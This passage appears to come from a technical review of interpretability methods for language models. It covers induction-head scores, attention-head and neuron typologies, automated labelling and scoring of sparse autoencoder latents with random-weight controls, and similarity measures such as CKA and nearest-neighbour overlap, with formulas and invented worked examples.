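An induction head compares tokens using the output of a head in an earlier layer, so a one-layer model cannot do this. The method works regardless of which tokens are involved, so *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) defines induction heads by their behaviour on repeated sequences of random tokens, where memorised phrases are no help. The head must attend to the token that followed the previous occurrence of the current one (*prefix matching*), and its output must raise that token's score (*copying*).

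A simple prefix-matching score is the average attention that a head puts on the right token during the second copy. For a sequence of $n$ different tokens shown twice, this is

$$S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=n+1}^{2n} A_{i,\,i-n+1}.$$

In the sequence "cup 7 red fog cup 7 red fog", the target for position 5, the second "cup", is position 2, the first "7". The targets for positions 6, 7 and 8 are 3, 4 and 5. If a head puts weights of 0.8, 0.9, 0.7 and 0.6 on these targets, its score is their average, 0.75. A head that spreads its attention evenly over every position so far would score about 0.16. A perfect previous-token head would score 0, since at position 5 it attends to position 4. A perfect *duplicate-token head* would also score 0, since at position 5 it attends to position 1, the earlier "cup".

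The score doesn't measure copying. A head could attend to all the right places and lower the model's scores for the tokens there, so a separate check is needed to confirm that the head's output at position 5 raises the model's score for "7".

Olsson and colleagues chose a behavioural definition partly because weights are much harder to analyse in large models with MLP layers. They also claim that induction heads complete approximate patterns as well as exact ones and may account for most *in-context learning*, meaning the improvement in a model's predictions as the text gets longer. Their ablations support this well in small attention-only models. For large models the evidence is mostly correlational. For example, the heads form at about the same time as in-context learning improves.

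Sorting by score also requires a cutoff. Balogh counted 16 induction heads, 11 previous-token heads and 3 heads that detect repeated words in GPT-2 small. These groups do not overlap, so 114 of the model's 144 heads belong to none of them. One cutoff will not suit every type. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) reports that the top scores in the small language model BLOOM-560M were 0.996 for previous-token heads and 0.972 for induction heads, but only 0.323 for duplicate-token heads.

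Oskin found that on ordinary prose, induction targets received only about 3.4% of the attention that did not go to sinks. This does not refute Olsson and colleagues, because novels seldom repeat long sequences and a small amount of attention can have a large effect. But a test on repeated random tokens leaves out most of what Mistral's heads attend to in a novel.

### Types based on human reasoning

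*Attention Heads of Large Language Models* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2024) surveys the heads that researchers had named by then and groups them into four stages taken from models of human problem-solving.

| Stage | Role | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge recalling | bring in facts stored in the weights | memory heads; negative heads, which favour "no" in yes-or-no questions |
| In-context identification | pick out relevant parts of the prompt | previous-token, duplicate-token and name mover heads |
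| Latent reasoning | combine the information | induction heads; successor heads, which go from one item in an ordered series to the next |
| Expression preparation | get the answer ready for output | amplification heads; coherence heads, which keep the answer in the user's language |

The stages roughly follow depth in the network, although a model can return to an earlier one. The survey is a useful guide to the literature up to 2024, but it is weak as a classification because its entries come from different models, tasks and methods, with no common test for placing a new head. It also splits the induction circuit, putting the previous-token head under in-context identification and the induction head under latent reasoning, though neither head is much use for induction without the other.

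In *Cognitive Mirrors*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) also started from human cognition but assigned heads to functions by experiment. Their dataset, CogQA, contains 570 questions divided into 3,402 subquestions, each with one of eight labels, including retrieval (finding information in the prompt), knowledge recall and mathematical calculation. GPT-4o divided the questions, and human annotators checked the results.

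Ma and colleagues ran six models with 3 to 9 billion parameters on the subquestions and averaged each head's output over the five most important tokens of the answer. They then trained a classifier to predict the label from these outputs. To measure a head's importance for a function, they multiplied its activation by the gradient of the classifier's score and averaged the result over examples. In Llama 3.1 8B, they selected 59 heads for mathematical calculation and 139 for inference this way.

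This procedure finds heads whose activity helps predict the label, but those heads may not carry out the function. For example, a head that only responds to digits would help identify maths questions. To test whether the selected heads carry out the functions, Ma and colleagues multiplied their outputs by a small factor such as 0.001 and counted how many answers stayed close to the original. When they suppressed the retrieval heads of Llama 3.1 8B, only 8% of retrieval answers stayed close, compared with 85% when they suppressed the same number of random heads.

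Those heads are clearly important, but they may not be specific to retrieval. Suppressing them left 33% of *recall* answers unchanged, while suppressing the recall heads left 38%. By this measure, the retrieval heads matter at least as much for recall as the recall heads do, though a second measure of similarity favours the recall heads. In Llama 3.2 3B, suppressing the maths heads left more maths answers unchanged (80%) than suppressing random heads did (70%). Ma and colleagues acknowledge that they assume one function per head, and that real heads may have several functions or change function with context.

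### Reading a head's function from its weights

MAPS, a method from Elhelo and Geva (2024), in *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*, needs no prompts to assign a type. For each head, it builds a table with a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary:

$$M = E\,W_{VO}\,U.$$

Here $E$ is the embedding matrix, $U$ is the unembedding matrix, and $W_{VO}$ is the product of the head's value and output weights. The entry in row $s$ and column $t$ estimates how strongly the head promotes token $t$ when it attends to token $s$.

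To test for a relation $R$, such as country to capital, Elhelo and Geva take a list $\mathcal{D}_R$ of token pairs that express it and calculate

$$\phi_R(M) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}_R|}\sum_{(s,t)\in \mathcal{D}_R}\mathbb{1}\big[t \text{ is among the top } k \text{ entries of row } s\big].$$

If the list has 20 countries and the correct capital is among the top $k$ entries for seven of them, the score is 0.35. For most relations $k$ is 10, or 25 for the Llama models, which have a larger vocabulary. A head counts as implementing the relation if it scores at least 0.15, so three correct capitals out of 20 are enough. Elhelo and Geva chose this cutoff after comparing real heads with randomly initialised ones, but it is a low bar for saying that a head implements the relation.

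They applied the method to 20 relations in six models, from GPT-2 xl to Llama 3.1 70B, and compared the scores with the heads' outputs on actual prompts. For most relations in Llama 3.1 8B, the correlation was between 0.71 and 0.95 when the head could attend only to the source word. It was weaker for some relations, such as products and the companies that make them (0.46). Context can also change what a head does. For the relation between a word and its last letter, the correlation fell from 0.67 to 0.36 once the head could attend to the rest of the prompt.

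The ablation results are stronger. In Pythia 12B, removing the highest-scoring heads reduced accuracy on capitals from 97% to 0%, while removing the same number of random heads reduced it only to 95%. Accuracy on control tasks hardly changed (89% to 90%). The heads for comparatives ("fast" to "faster") were less specific. Removing them reduced accuracy on that task from 91% to 20%, but also reduced accuracy on the control tasks from 92% to 63%. Each test could remove up to 150 heads, so these results support the type as a group more than any single head in it.

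MAPS can also work without a list of relations. It selects the tokens that a head's weights amplify most, and GPT-4o describes any pattern in what the head maps them to. In GPT-2 xl and Pythia 6.9B, GPT-4o found a pattern for 62% of heads, including one that maps units of time to longer ones, such as day to month and month to year. In a human study, GPT-4o was correct about whether there was a pattern 80% of the time.

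Because MAPS uses only the value and output weights, it shows what a head would output for a token but not when the head would attend to it. An induction head and a duplicate-token head could therefore look the same if both copy. MAPS is also limited to relations between single tokens, and it finds less in early layers, where the activations may not yet correspond to output tokens.

### Types of neurons

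Sorting neurons has a longer history in vision models. *An Overview of Early Vision in InceptionV1* (2020) covers that model's first five layers, which have about a thousand neurons. Researchers sorted these by hand into families such as colour contrast, curves and boundaries, mainly by what the neurons respond to. In language models, responses are often harder to name, but neurons can also be sorted by their weights. As *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024) explains, a neuron's input weights determine when it activates and its output weights determine its later effects.

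Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, classify neurons by comparing these weights. They studied 12 recent models that use *gated* neurons, which read from the residual stream twice. With $x$ as the (normalised) stream, the activation is

$$\text{Swish}(w_{\text{gate}}\cdot x)\,(w_{\text{in}}\cdot x),$$

and the neuron adds this number times $w_{\text{out}}$ to the stream. Swish is close to a ReLU but dips slightly below zero for negative inputs. (Two of the models use a similar function.) The six classes depend on the cosine similarity of $w_{\text{out}}$ to each of the other two vectors, with a cutoff of 0.5.

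| $w_{\text{in}}$ and $w_{\text{out}}$ | $w_{\text{gate}}$ on the same line as $w_{\text{out}}$ | $w_{\text{gate}}$ roughly perpendicular to $w_{\text{out}}$ |
|---|---|---|
| same direction | enrichment | conditional enrichment |
| opposite directions | depletion | conditional depletion |
| roughly perpendicular | proportional change | orthogonal output |

An enrichment neuron strengthens a direction that is already present. In OLMo-7B, for example, one such neuron detects that "review" is a likely next word and makes it more likely. A conditional enrichment neuron might do this only if the model also predicts a verb. Depletion neurons weaken the direction they detect.

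In Llama 3.2 3B, 25% of neurons write to a direction they also read from, and more than 80% of these are conditional enrichment neurons. In all 12 models, conditional enrichment neurons dominate the early-middle layers, while the last layers tend towards depletion. This consistency is good evidence that the weights reflect something systematic, but the boundaries between the classes are more arbitrary. Many "orthogonal output" neurons belong to clusters centred above or below zero similarity, so the cutoff separates neurons that differ only in degree.

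Two perpendicular directions can both be similar to a third. For example, (1, 0) and (0, 1) each have a cosine of about 0.71 with (1, 1). A neuron that reads along two perpendicular directions can therefore test for the same concept twice, which Gerstner and Schütze call *double checking*. So a "condition" in the table may be the same concept rather than a separate one.

One depletion neuron in OLMo-7B, 31.9634, can do the opposite of what its weights suggest. Its input vector points roughly towards "again", while its gate and output vectors point roughly the other way. Suppose "again" is weakly present, so that the gate value is −0.5 and the input value is 0.6. Swish turns −0.5 into about −0.19, and multiplying this by 0.6 gives an activation of about −0.11. The negative activation reverses the output vector, so the neuron makes "again" slightly more likely. Gerstner and Schütze found this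 on real text, for instance after "once". They had not yet run ablations, and they chose their case studies from neurons in the last layers that they expected to be easy to interpret.

### Components with several roles

A type is most informative if its members do one main thing. Oskin tested whether attention heads do by dividing their attention into twelve operations according to where it lands, such as the previous token, an induction target or content at least 65 tokens back. Excluding attention sinks, the median head's most common operation accounted for only 23% of its attention. Oskin classed 1,005 of the 1,024 heads as diffuse, 18 as mixed and one as nearly pure.

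Those numbers depend on how broadly the operations are defined. When Oskin merged them into four families, 191 heads became nearly pure, all of them attending to nearby tokens. The census also covers only where heads attend, and a head could attend to many places but always write the same kind of information. Elhelo and Geva used MAPS to study what heads write and still found mixed roles. Depending on the model, between 11% and 38% of the heads to which they could assign a relation had relations from more than one category (for example, translation and general knowledge). That is probably an underestimate, because their list had only 20 relations.

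Some typologies avoid mixed roles by allowing only one label. *Geometric Analysis of Token Selection in Multi-Head Attention* (2026) finds the source token that contributes most at each position, measured by attention weight times the length of the value vector. It labels a head a "retriever" if that token is most often the current one, a "mixer" if it is most often the first one, and a "reset" head otherwise. This method needs no cutoff, but it hides a head's less frequent roles. On the repeated sequence above, an induction head would normally be labelled "reset", which is intended for heads with no particular source, even though its source is very specific.

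A single neuron can also have several roles. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (2026) splits the gate weights of one neuron in Gemma 2 2B into channels, including ones for time words, negation and user-interface programming terms. Sentences written to match a channel activated the neuron more strongly than neutral sentences did. Assigning this neuron a single type would leave out most of what it responds to.

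### Backup heads

Ablation is less reliable when components compensate for one another. In the standard example, from Wang and colleagues, GPT-2 small has to complete a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John bought flowers for" with "Mary". *Name mover heads* copy the name to the end of the sentence. *Backup name mover heads* normally do little of this but take over when the name movers are removed.

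For example, suppose a name mover adds 3 points to the score of "Mary" and its backup adds nothing, but the backup adds 2 points when the name mover is ablated. Ablating the name mover then lowers the score by only 1 point, which understates its normal role. Ablating only the backup doesn't change the score, so the backup appears to have no role. The score drops by the full 3 points only when both are ablated.

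An attention head's weights can reveal its function even when the head is inactive. MAPS recovered the known name movers in GPT-2 small and found 25 more heads with similar operations that earlier studies had not reported. Elhelo and Geva suggest that related tasks may activate these heads. Some could also be backups, but showing that would require ablating the heads they might replace.

### Types that depend on the prompts

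Researchers define most types using a particular set of prompts, and a head's type can change when the prompts do. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Propositional Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) sorts heads into splitting, transmission and fact-retrieval roles on short logic problems. Changing the order of the prompt raised the number of splitting heads in Qwen3-8B from 66 to 116. All three roles appeared under both orders in all four models tested, which suggests that the roles are more stable than the sets of heads that perform them.

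In models that also take images, *Unveiling Visual Perception in Language Models* (Bi, Guo and colleagues, 2024) identified "visual heads" by how much they attend to the image. Some heads focused on the image only when the question named the object, as in "How many people are in the picture?", and not when it asked about objects in general. The score also depends on the amount of input, and in one 7-billion-parameter model, almost every head scored higher in a version that divides the image into more tokens. The text there was only about 4% as long as the image, so even a head that spread its attention evenly would score highly.

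A type can look more reliable than it is when it is tested on prompts chosen because it worked on them. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) describes a group of seven neurons for copying from the context and measures how well subsets of the group preserve the model's predictions. The test used 100 prompts on which the whole group had already passed tests of necessity and sufficiency, so the results can show which neurons matter when the group works, but not how often it works.

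A control experiment can show that a head was assigned to the wrong type. Balogh first classified four heads in GPT-2 small as detectors of repeated words and compared them to *Bloom filters*, compact data structures that check whether an item belongs to a set and give more false alarms as they fill up. Head L3H0 fitted the formula for false alarms almost perfectly, but the longer texts in that test also contained more distinct words. When Balogh fixed the length at 200 tokens, L3H0 gave a false alarm on every new word, however few distinct words the text contained. The head was attending to everything earlier in the text, so Balogh reclassified it.

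The other three heads passed this control, but the evidence for them is not equally strong. L0H1 and L0H5 gave false alarms on at most 4% of new words. L1H11 gave false alarms on 63% of new words when the text contained five distinct words, and on all new words when it contained 50 or more. Balogh reports a perfect fit to the Bloom filter formula for L1H11, but the formula has two adjustable parameters, and only two of the five measurements were below 100%.

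## How large sets of features are labelled and counted

GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, few enough for a person to examine one at a time. But a single SAE can have more than 100,000 latents, so researchers usually have a language model write a description, or *label*, for each one. In 2023, Bills and colleagues used GPT-4 to label all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL, and others soon applied the method to SAE latents.

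### From examples to a score

A researcher runs the model on a large body of text and saves the passages on which a latent is most active. A language model reads these passages and writes a label. A judge, usually also a language model, then gets the label and some new passages and predicts where the latent is active. The label's score measures how accurate these predictions are.

*Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (Muchane, Richardson and colleagues, 2025) shows some of the passages that most strongly activate one latent from Gemma 2 2B. They include "their recent nuptials", "Sigebert's betrothed", "the short film Shaadi" (*shaadi* is Hindi for marriage) and "48 sati svadba" (a Serbian reality show about weddings). A language model might label this latent "marriage and weddings, in several languages".

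To score such a label, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Token Scale*, give the judge eight passages, four of which activate the latent. If the judge picks a share $r^+$ of the active passages and rejects a share $r^-$ of the inactive ones, the score is

$$I = \frac{2\,r^+ r^-}{r^+ + r^-},$$

or zero if both shares are zero. *SAEBench* (2025), a benchmark for SAEs, uses a simpler score, which *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) defines as the share of held-out passages that the judge classifies correctly. With invented results, three possible labels for the marriage latent might compare as follows.

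| Label | Active passages picked | Inactive passages rejected | Share correct | $I$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| marriage and weddings, in several languages | 4 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 0.88 | 0.86 |
| English words for weddings | 2 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| family life | 4 of 4 | 1 of 4 | 0.63 | 0.40 |

The share correct penalises a broad label such as "family life" only lightly. If a label were so broad that the judge picked every passage, the share correct would still be one half, but $I$ would be zero.

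In *detection*, the judge decides which passages activate a latent. In *fuzzing*, some tokens in each passage are marked, and the judge decides whether the marks are in the right place. For the marriage latent, a mark on "Shaadi" would be right and a mark on "film" would be wrong. Bills and colleagues used *simulation*, which needs more computation. The judge predicts the activation on every token, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and real values. Feldhus and Kopf (2025), in *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, report that only about 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons scored 0.8 or more. They also warn that a high score may partly reflect the judge's skill at spotting patterns.

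### Public catalogues

Neuronpedia is a public website where researchers can look up latents and download their labels and statistics, such as how often each latent is active. Many of these latents come from suites of ready-made SAEs. Gemma Scope (2024) covers Google's Gemma 2 models, and Gemma Scope 2 (2025) includes SAEs for Gemma 3. Llama Scope provides millions of latents for Llama 3.1 8B.

Catalogues grow quickly because every layer needs its own dictionary. One SAE with 16,384 latents for each of the 26 layers of Gemma 2 2B gives about 426,000 entries, and a suite may include several widths and sparsity levels per layer. Earlier results on splitting and seeds suggest that the number of entries is not the number of features in the model.

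*The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) tests whether interpretability methods can uncover quirks that researchers deliberately trained into a model. For its SAE tests, it ran a 1-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model on prompts unrelated to the quirk and ranked the latents of one Gemma Scope 2 dictionary in two ways, by activation and by how much their activation had changed from the original model. It kept up to 150 latents from each ranking and downloaded their labels from Neuronpedia. A misleading label could therefore hide a quirk even if the SAE had captured it. The study could not run this test on its other models because ready-made SAEs exist for only some models.

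### Six classes of dense latents

Some latents are hard to label because they are active so often. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, call a latent *dense* if it is active on more than 10% of tokens. SAEs are supposed to find sparse features, so dense latents might be a fault of the training method.

To test this, Sun and colleagues took an SAE for layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B, removed the subspace spanned by its dense latents from the model's activations, and trained a new SAE on what remained. The new SAE learned almost no dense latents. Removing the subspace of an equal number of non-dense latents did not have this effect. This is good evidence that the dense signal comes from the model's activations rather than from SAE training.

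Dense latents often come in pairs that point in nearly opposite directions. A latent's strength can't be negative, so an SAE needs two latents to represent a quantity that can be positive or negative. A count of features should arguably treat such a pair as one feature.

Sun and colleagues sorted dense latents from Gemma Scope into six classes, each with its own test.

| Class | What the latents track | Test |
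|---|---|---|
| Position | distance from the start of the sentence, paragraph or text | rank correlation with that distance stronger than 0.4, positive or negative |
| Context-binding | whichever topic is current in a given text | pushing activations along the latent's direction moves the output towards that topic |
| Nullspace | directions that the unembedding matrix almost ignores | more than 0.2 of the encoder vector's length lies in the ten most ignored directions |
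| Alphabet | the first letter of the next token | at least 90 of the 100 tokens it most promotes, or most suppresses, start with the same character |
| Meaningful-word | nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs | word class predicts when the latent is active, with an AUC of about 0.8 (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect) |
| PCA | the direction in which activations vary most | cosine similarity above 0.75 with that direction |

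Nullspace latents have little direct influence on which token the model predicts next, but some affect how confident it is. When Sun and colleagues ablated these, the spread of the model's predictions changed much more than when they ablated random latents. The effect shrank when they froze the rescaling step before the output, which suggests the model adjusts its confidence through that step. Other nullspace latents had almost no effect, so the class may contain more than one kind of component.

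Context-binding latents are a problem for any catalogue that gives each entry one fixed label. One pair of these latents seemed to separate facts about casinos from the search for a buyer in one text, and healthcare from a press conference in another. Sun and colleagues pushed the model's activations towards each latent and asked a judge which latent's example passages the resulting text resembled. The judge was unsure 4% of the time when the examples came from the same text and 71% of the time when they came from other texts. The pair may mark whichever topic is current, although Sun and colleagues cannot rule out a fixed meaning that is hard to put into words.

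The six tests measure different things, including activity, weights and effects on the output, so a latent could pass more than one. Their results depend on the layer. At layer 25, the final layer, 40% of dense latents are nullspace latents and 20% are alphabet latents, and no other layer has dense alphabet latents. Overall, Sun and colleagues explained less than half of the dense latents. They suspect that some of the rest are noisy mixtures of sparse features.

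### Surface patterns and concepts

Many latents that are easy to label respond only to a particular word or piece of formatting. In September 2026, Wang and colleagues published a census that estimates how many latents represent something more general. They trained several kinds of SAE, each with 65,536 latents, on one layer of Qwen3.5-9B-Base and sampled 1,000 latents from each. A language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, saw ten passages that strongly activated the latent, all from different documents, and chose one of three levels:

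- **Level 0:** no reusable rule covers at least six passages.
- **Level 1:** one surface rule, such as an exact word, a fixed phrase, a name or a punctuation mark, explains at least eight.
- **Level 2:** one concept or function is the best explanation for at least six.

A latent passes if it is at level 2 and no single surface rule explains the pattern. The marriage latent would probably pass, since "nuptials", "betrothed" and "Shaadi" share a meaning but not a spelling. A latent that responds only to Albert Einstein's name would probably fail, because names count as surface patterns under the rubric.

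In a standard SAE, which reconstructs the activations at each token, 17.2% of latents passed. A variant that encourages similar latents on neighbouring tokens did no better, at 16.8%. The rate was 34.8% for an SAE that reconstructs the average activation over a passage of 32 to 512 tokens. Wang and colleagues argue that reconstructing every token separately makes an SAE use much of its capacity to represent wording and formatting.

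The difference is far larger than the sampling error of about three percentage points either way, and the judging was blind to which SAE a latent came from. But Wang and colleagues were testing their own method, and the result depends on one language model's judgement of what counts as a concept. The 82.8% of standard latents that failed include both surface patterns and latents for which the judge found no rule, and the published figures do not separate the two.

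Labels contain some information about which latents are stable, meaning that they will reappear in another training run. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the word "phrase" appears in 32% of the labels of stable latents but only 4% of the labels of unstable ones. Labels of unstable latents more often mention substrings. From the label alone, GPT-5 could classify a latent as stable or unstable with 88% accuracy.

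### Good labels for untrained networks

An accurate label might describe something the network learned, or only a pattern that was already in the text. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested for this difference in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* by training SAEs on Pythia models with random weights. Some were copies from before training, and others were trained models whose weights the researchers had replaced with random numbers of the same mean and variance. Llama 3.1 70B then labelled 100 latents from each SAE and judged the labels by fuzzing.

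For the largest model, Pythia 6.9B, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. In another control, Heap and colleagues gave each token a new random vector every time it appeared, and the scores fell almost to chance.

This second control suggests an explanation. In a random network, the word "wedding" still starts with the same vector each time, and the layers transform that vector in a fixed way. An SAE can find the resulting direction, and "the word *wedding*" is then an accurate label. More generally, suppose the input vectors are sparse combinations of directions, $\mathbf{x} = D\mathbf{z}$, where most entries of $\mathbf{z}$ are zero. Multiplying by a random matrix $W$ gives

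$$W\mathbf{x} = (WD)\,\mathbf{z}.$$

The directions have changed but the sparse strengths $\mathbf{z}$ have not, so an SAE may still be able to recover them. In toy experiments, Heap and colleagues also found signs that random networks can make their inputs sparser. They do not determine which effect matters more in a transformer.

Heap and colleagues found that a different measure, the entropy of the tokens on which each latent was active, did separate trained models from random ones. A latent that responds to a single token has an entropy of 0 bits, while one that responds equally to "wedding", "marriage", "nuptials" and "bride" has 2 bits. In trained models, entropy rose with depth, as expected if later layers represent more abstract features. In random models, it tended to be lower and did not rise in the same way. However, entropy was also high in the control with a new vector for each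 token, so high entropy alone does not show that a latent is abstract.

The results are less extreme for smaller models. Bricken and colleagues had earlier found that label scores clearly separated trained from random one-layer transformers, and Heap and colleagues also found a gap in small Pythia models. Karvonen and colleagues got much better results from trained chess models than from random ones. Heap and colleagues reply that chess differs from language, where many concepts correspond to rare words. A useful chess concept, such as a knight attacking two pieces at once, need not be rare.

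*SAEBench* repeated the comparison on Pythia 1B, using detection instead of fuzzing. SAEs for the trained model scored only slightly higher on labels than SAEs for the random model, but much higher on *sparse probing*, which measures how well a few latents can predict a known property of the text. The sparse probing result is hard to interpret because simple classifiers trained directly on a random model's activations also do worse. The SAEs for the random model did better on one of the other tests, which removes individual concepts.

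Some methods pass a random-weight control. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) looks for features in small groups of a model's raw dimensions, without an SAE. Its automatic search, which returned up to 200 features, found none in versions of Qwen 3.5-4B and Gemma 3-4B with random weights. In Mistral 7B with random weights, it found one, for a group of tokens with no common meaning.

Heap and colleagues argue that a high average label score is not evidence that SAEs learn anything from training, though they do not claim that SAEs learn nothing from it. Their argument mostly holds up against the replies. A catalogue that reports such a score should also report the score for a random version of the same model.

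### Random directions in the SAE

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained language model and randomised parts of the SAE instead. In one version, the decoder directions stayed at their random starting values. In another, the encoder stayed at its random starting values, which largely fixed what makes each latent active. In a third, called "soft-frozen", each decoder direction could move but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point.

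On Gemma 2 2B, label scores were 0.87 for the restricted SAEs and 0.90 for fully trained ones. The gap was also small for sparse probing (0.69 and 0.72), and the restricted SAEs scored slightly higher on a test of editing facts (0.73 and 0.72).

The soft-frozen version can still learn a good deal. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a random starting direction $\mathbf{a}$ is almost perpendicular to any particular feature direction $\mathbf{b}$, but the latent can move to $0.8\,\mathbf{a} + 0.6\,\mathbf{b}$, which has a cosine similarity of about 0.6 with the feature. The high scores of the soft-frozen version are therefore weaker evidence against SAEs than those of the fully frozen versions.

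Random baselines can also change the interpretation of a study's results. *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry* (2026) used an SAE to detect whether a model had undergone supervised fine-tuning (further training on example answers). Detection worked just as well when random directions replaced the SAE's encoder. The paper concludes that the detection is not evidence about the SAE's learned features, although it tested only one set of random directions.

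### Broad labels and weak activations

Language models tend to write labels that are too general, and Feldhus and Kopf note that the wording depends on both the model and the prompt. Wang and colleagues prompted their labelling model to name a topic, style or function and not to look for a trigger word. This suits latents that respond to whole passages, but a latent that responds only to the word "wait" might get a label such as "delays and changes of plan".

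A label based on the strongest activations may also fail to describe the weaker ones. Suppose the marriage latent is active on 1,000 passages. The strongest 50 are all about marriage, but only 400 of the other 950 are, and the rest are about families or contracts. Labelling the latent from the top 50 would give "marriage", and a test on similarly strong passages would support that label, but it would fit only about 45% of a random sample of active passages. The weak activations of the curve detector 3b:379 are a milder case. The census of concepts has the same limitation, because the judge was given only strong activations.

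Feldhus and Kopf cite work by Haider and colleagues (2025) which suggests that a component can represent different concepts at different activation strengths. One remedy is to draw test passages from the whole range of activations. Another is to allow several labels per component, as in PRISM, which Kopf and colleagues developed for components with more than one meaning.

Most scores also test only what activates a latent. A researcher can test its effect by increasing the latent's activity and checking whether the output changes as the label predicts. Feldhus and Kopf consider this kind of test the most rigorous. It is especially relevant to alphabet latents because Sun and colleagues identified them by the tokens they promote or suppress, which a label based only on the activating passages could easily miss.

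## How similar two models' representations are

Researchers can compare two models without cataloguing the parts of either, by giving both the same inputs and measuring how alike their representations are. They have to choose what counts as alike, and this choice accounts for much of a 2026 dispute about whether large models are coming to represent the world in the same way.

### Relations instead of coordinates

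Neuron 12 in one network has no particular connection to neuron 12 in another, even if the networks differ only in random seed. Lin, Herbst and Jegelka (2026) point out in *Learning to Compare Neural Representations from Parameterized Computation Graphs* that relabelling a network's hidden units changes its weights but not its function, so training doesn't favour any one numbering. A transformer's residual stream also has no preferred axes. Many pairs of models differ in width too, so one may produce 768 numbers per input and the other 4,096.

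One way to compare two models is to search for individual neurons or features that match. Similarity measures avoid this search by comparing how each model's vectors for different inputs relate to one another. Rotating all of a model's vectors changes their coordinates, but the vectors for "sparrow" and "eagle" stay the same distance apart. For $n$ inputs, each model gives an $n \times n$ table of distances or inner products, so the two tables are the same size even if the models have different widths.

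Similarity measures vary in which differences between two representations they ignore. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) defines the common measures, and these definitions imply the following.

| Measure | Gives a perfect score if |
|---|---|
| Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) | an invertible linear map turns one representation into the other |
| Linear centred kernel alignment (CKA) | a rotation or reflection, a shift and one overall rescaling do so |
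| Representational similarity analysis (RSA) | both models put all pairs of inputs in the same order of distance |
| Mutual nearest-neighbour overlap | each input has the same nearest neighbours in both models |

In *Mind over metrics*, an essay for neuroscientists in The Transmitter, Alex Williams cites a review that counted well over 30 measures, some of them nearly identical under different names. He also separates these geometric measures from predictive ones, which test how well one system's activity predicts the other's. Prediction can work in only one direction. If model A represents everything that B does and much more, A's activations predict B's but not the reverse.

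### CKA and neighbour overlap

Most of the dispute concerns two measures. For linear CKA, let $X$ and $Y$ hold the two representations, with one row per input and the mean subtracted from each column. Then

$$\text{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\lVert X^\top Y\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^\top Y\rVert_F},$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The score runs from 0 to 1. It is high if pairs of inputs with a large inner product in one model also have a large one in the other. When each model produces only one number per input, CKA is simply the squared correlation.

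Mutual nearest-neighbour overlap uses the set $N_X(i)$ of the $k$ inputs closest to input $i$ in the first model, and the same for the second:

$$\text{overlap}_k(X,Y) = \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \frac{|N_X(i)\cap N_Y(i)|}{k}.$$

Here are three invented models that place five inputs along a line.

| Input | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| sparrow | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| eagle | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| aeroplane | 3 | 6 | 3 |
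| bus | 7 | 8 | 80 |
| car | 8 | 9 | 81 |

With $k = 2$, the aeroplane's nearest neighbours are the eagle and the sparrow in model A, but the bus and the car in model B. The other four inputs have the same two neighbours in both models, so the overlap between A and B is $(1+1+0+1+1)/5 = 0.8$. The overlap between A and C is 1, because moving the bus and the car far away does not change any input's two nearest neighbours.

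CKA is nearly the same for the two comparisons, at 0.92 for A and B and 0.91 for A and C. So whether B or C is more like A depends on whether one cares about the aeroplane's nearest neighbours or about the distances.

### What unrelated models score

Neither measure gives zero for unrelated representations. If one model's $k$ neighbours were chosen at random from the other $n-1$ inputs, each would have a $k/(n-1)$ chance of being among the other model's neighbours, so the expected overlap is $k/(n-1)$. With $k=10$ and $n=1{,}024$, this is about 0.01. In the five-input example it is 0.5, so the 0.8 there is only 0.3 above chance.

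The chance level for CKA depends on width. Suppose $X$ and $Y$ both have width $d$ and contain independent random numbers from a standard normal distribution. Dividing each of the three products in the formula by $n-1$ leaves the ratio unchanged. Each entry of $X^\top Y/(n-1)$ is then a sample covariance between unrelated quantities, and its average square is $1/(n-1)$. The numerator is the sum of $d^2$ such squares, so it is about $d^2/n$.

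In the denominator, $X^\top X/(n-1)$ has $d$ diagonal entries close to 1, plus off-diagonal noise that again adds about $d^2/n$. This gives

$$\text{CKA} \approx \frac{d^2/n}{d + d^2/n} = \frac{d}{n+d}.$$

With 1,024 inputs, two unrelated representations would score about 0.11 at width 128, 0.5 at width 1,024, and 0.8 at width 4,096. When there are many more dimensions than inputs, almost all the vectors within each model are nearly perpendicular to one another. The two tables of inner products then look alike, because in each table every input is about equally unlike every other.

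Trained networks don't spread their activations evenly over all their dimensions, so the real baseline is lower. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, give an exact formula for it. If the inputs of one model are paired at random with those of the other, the average CKA is

$$\frac{\sqrt{P_X P_Y}}{n-1}, \qquad P_X = \frac{(\text{tr}\,K_X)^2}{\lVert K_X\rVert_F^2},$$

where $K_X = XX^\top$ is the table of inner products and $P_X$ measures how many dimensions the representation effectively uses. Two layers with an effective dimension of 100 would have a baseline of about 0.1 on 1,024 inputs, however wide they were.

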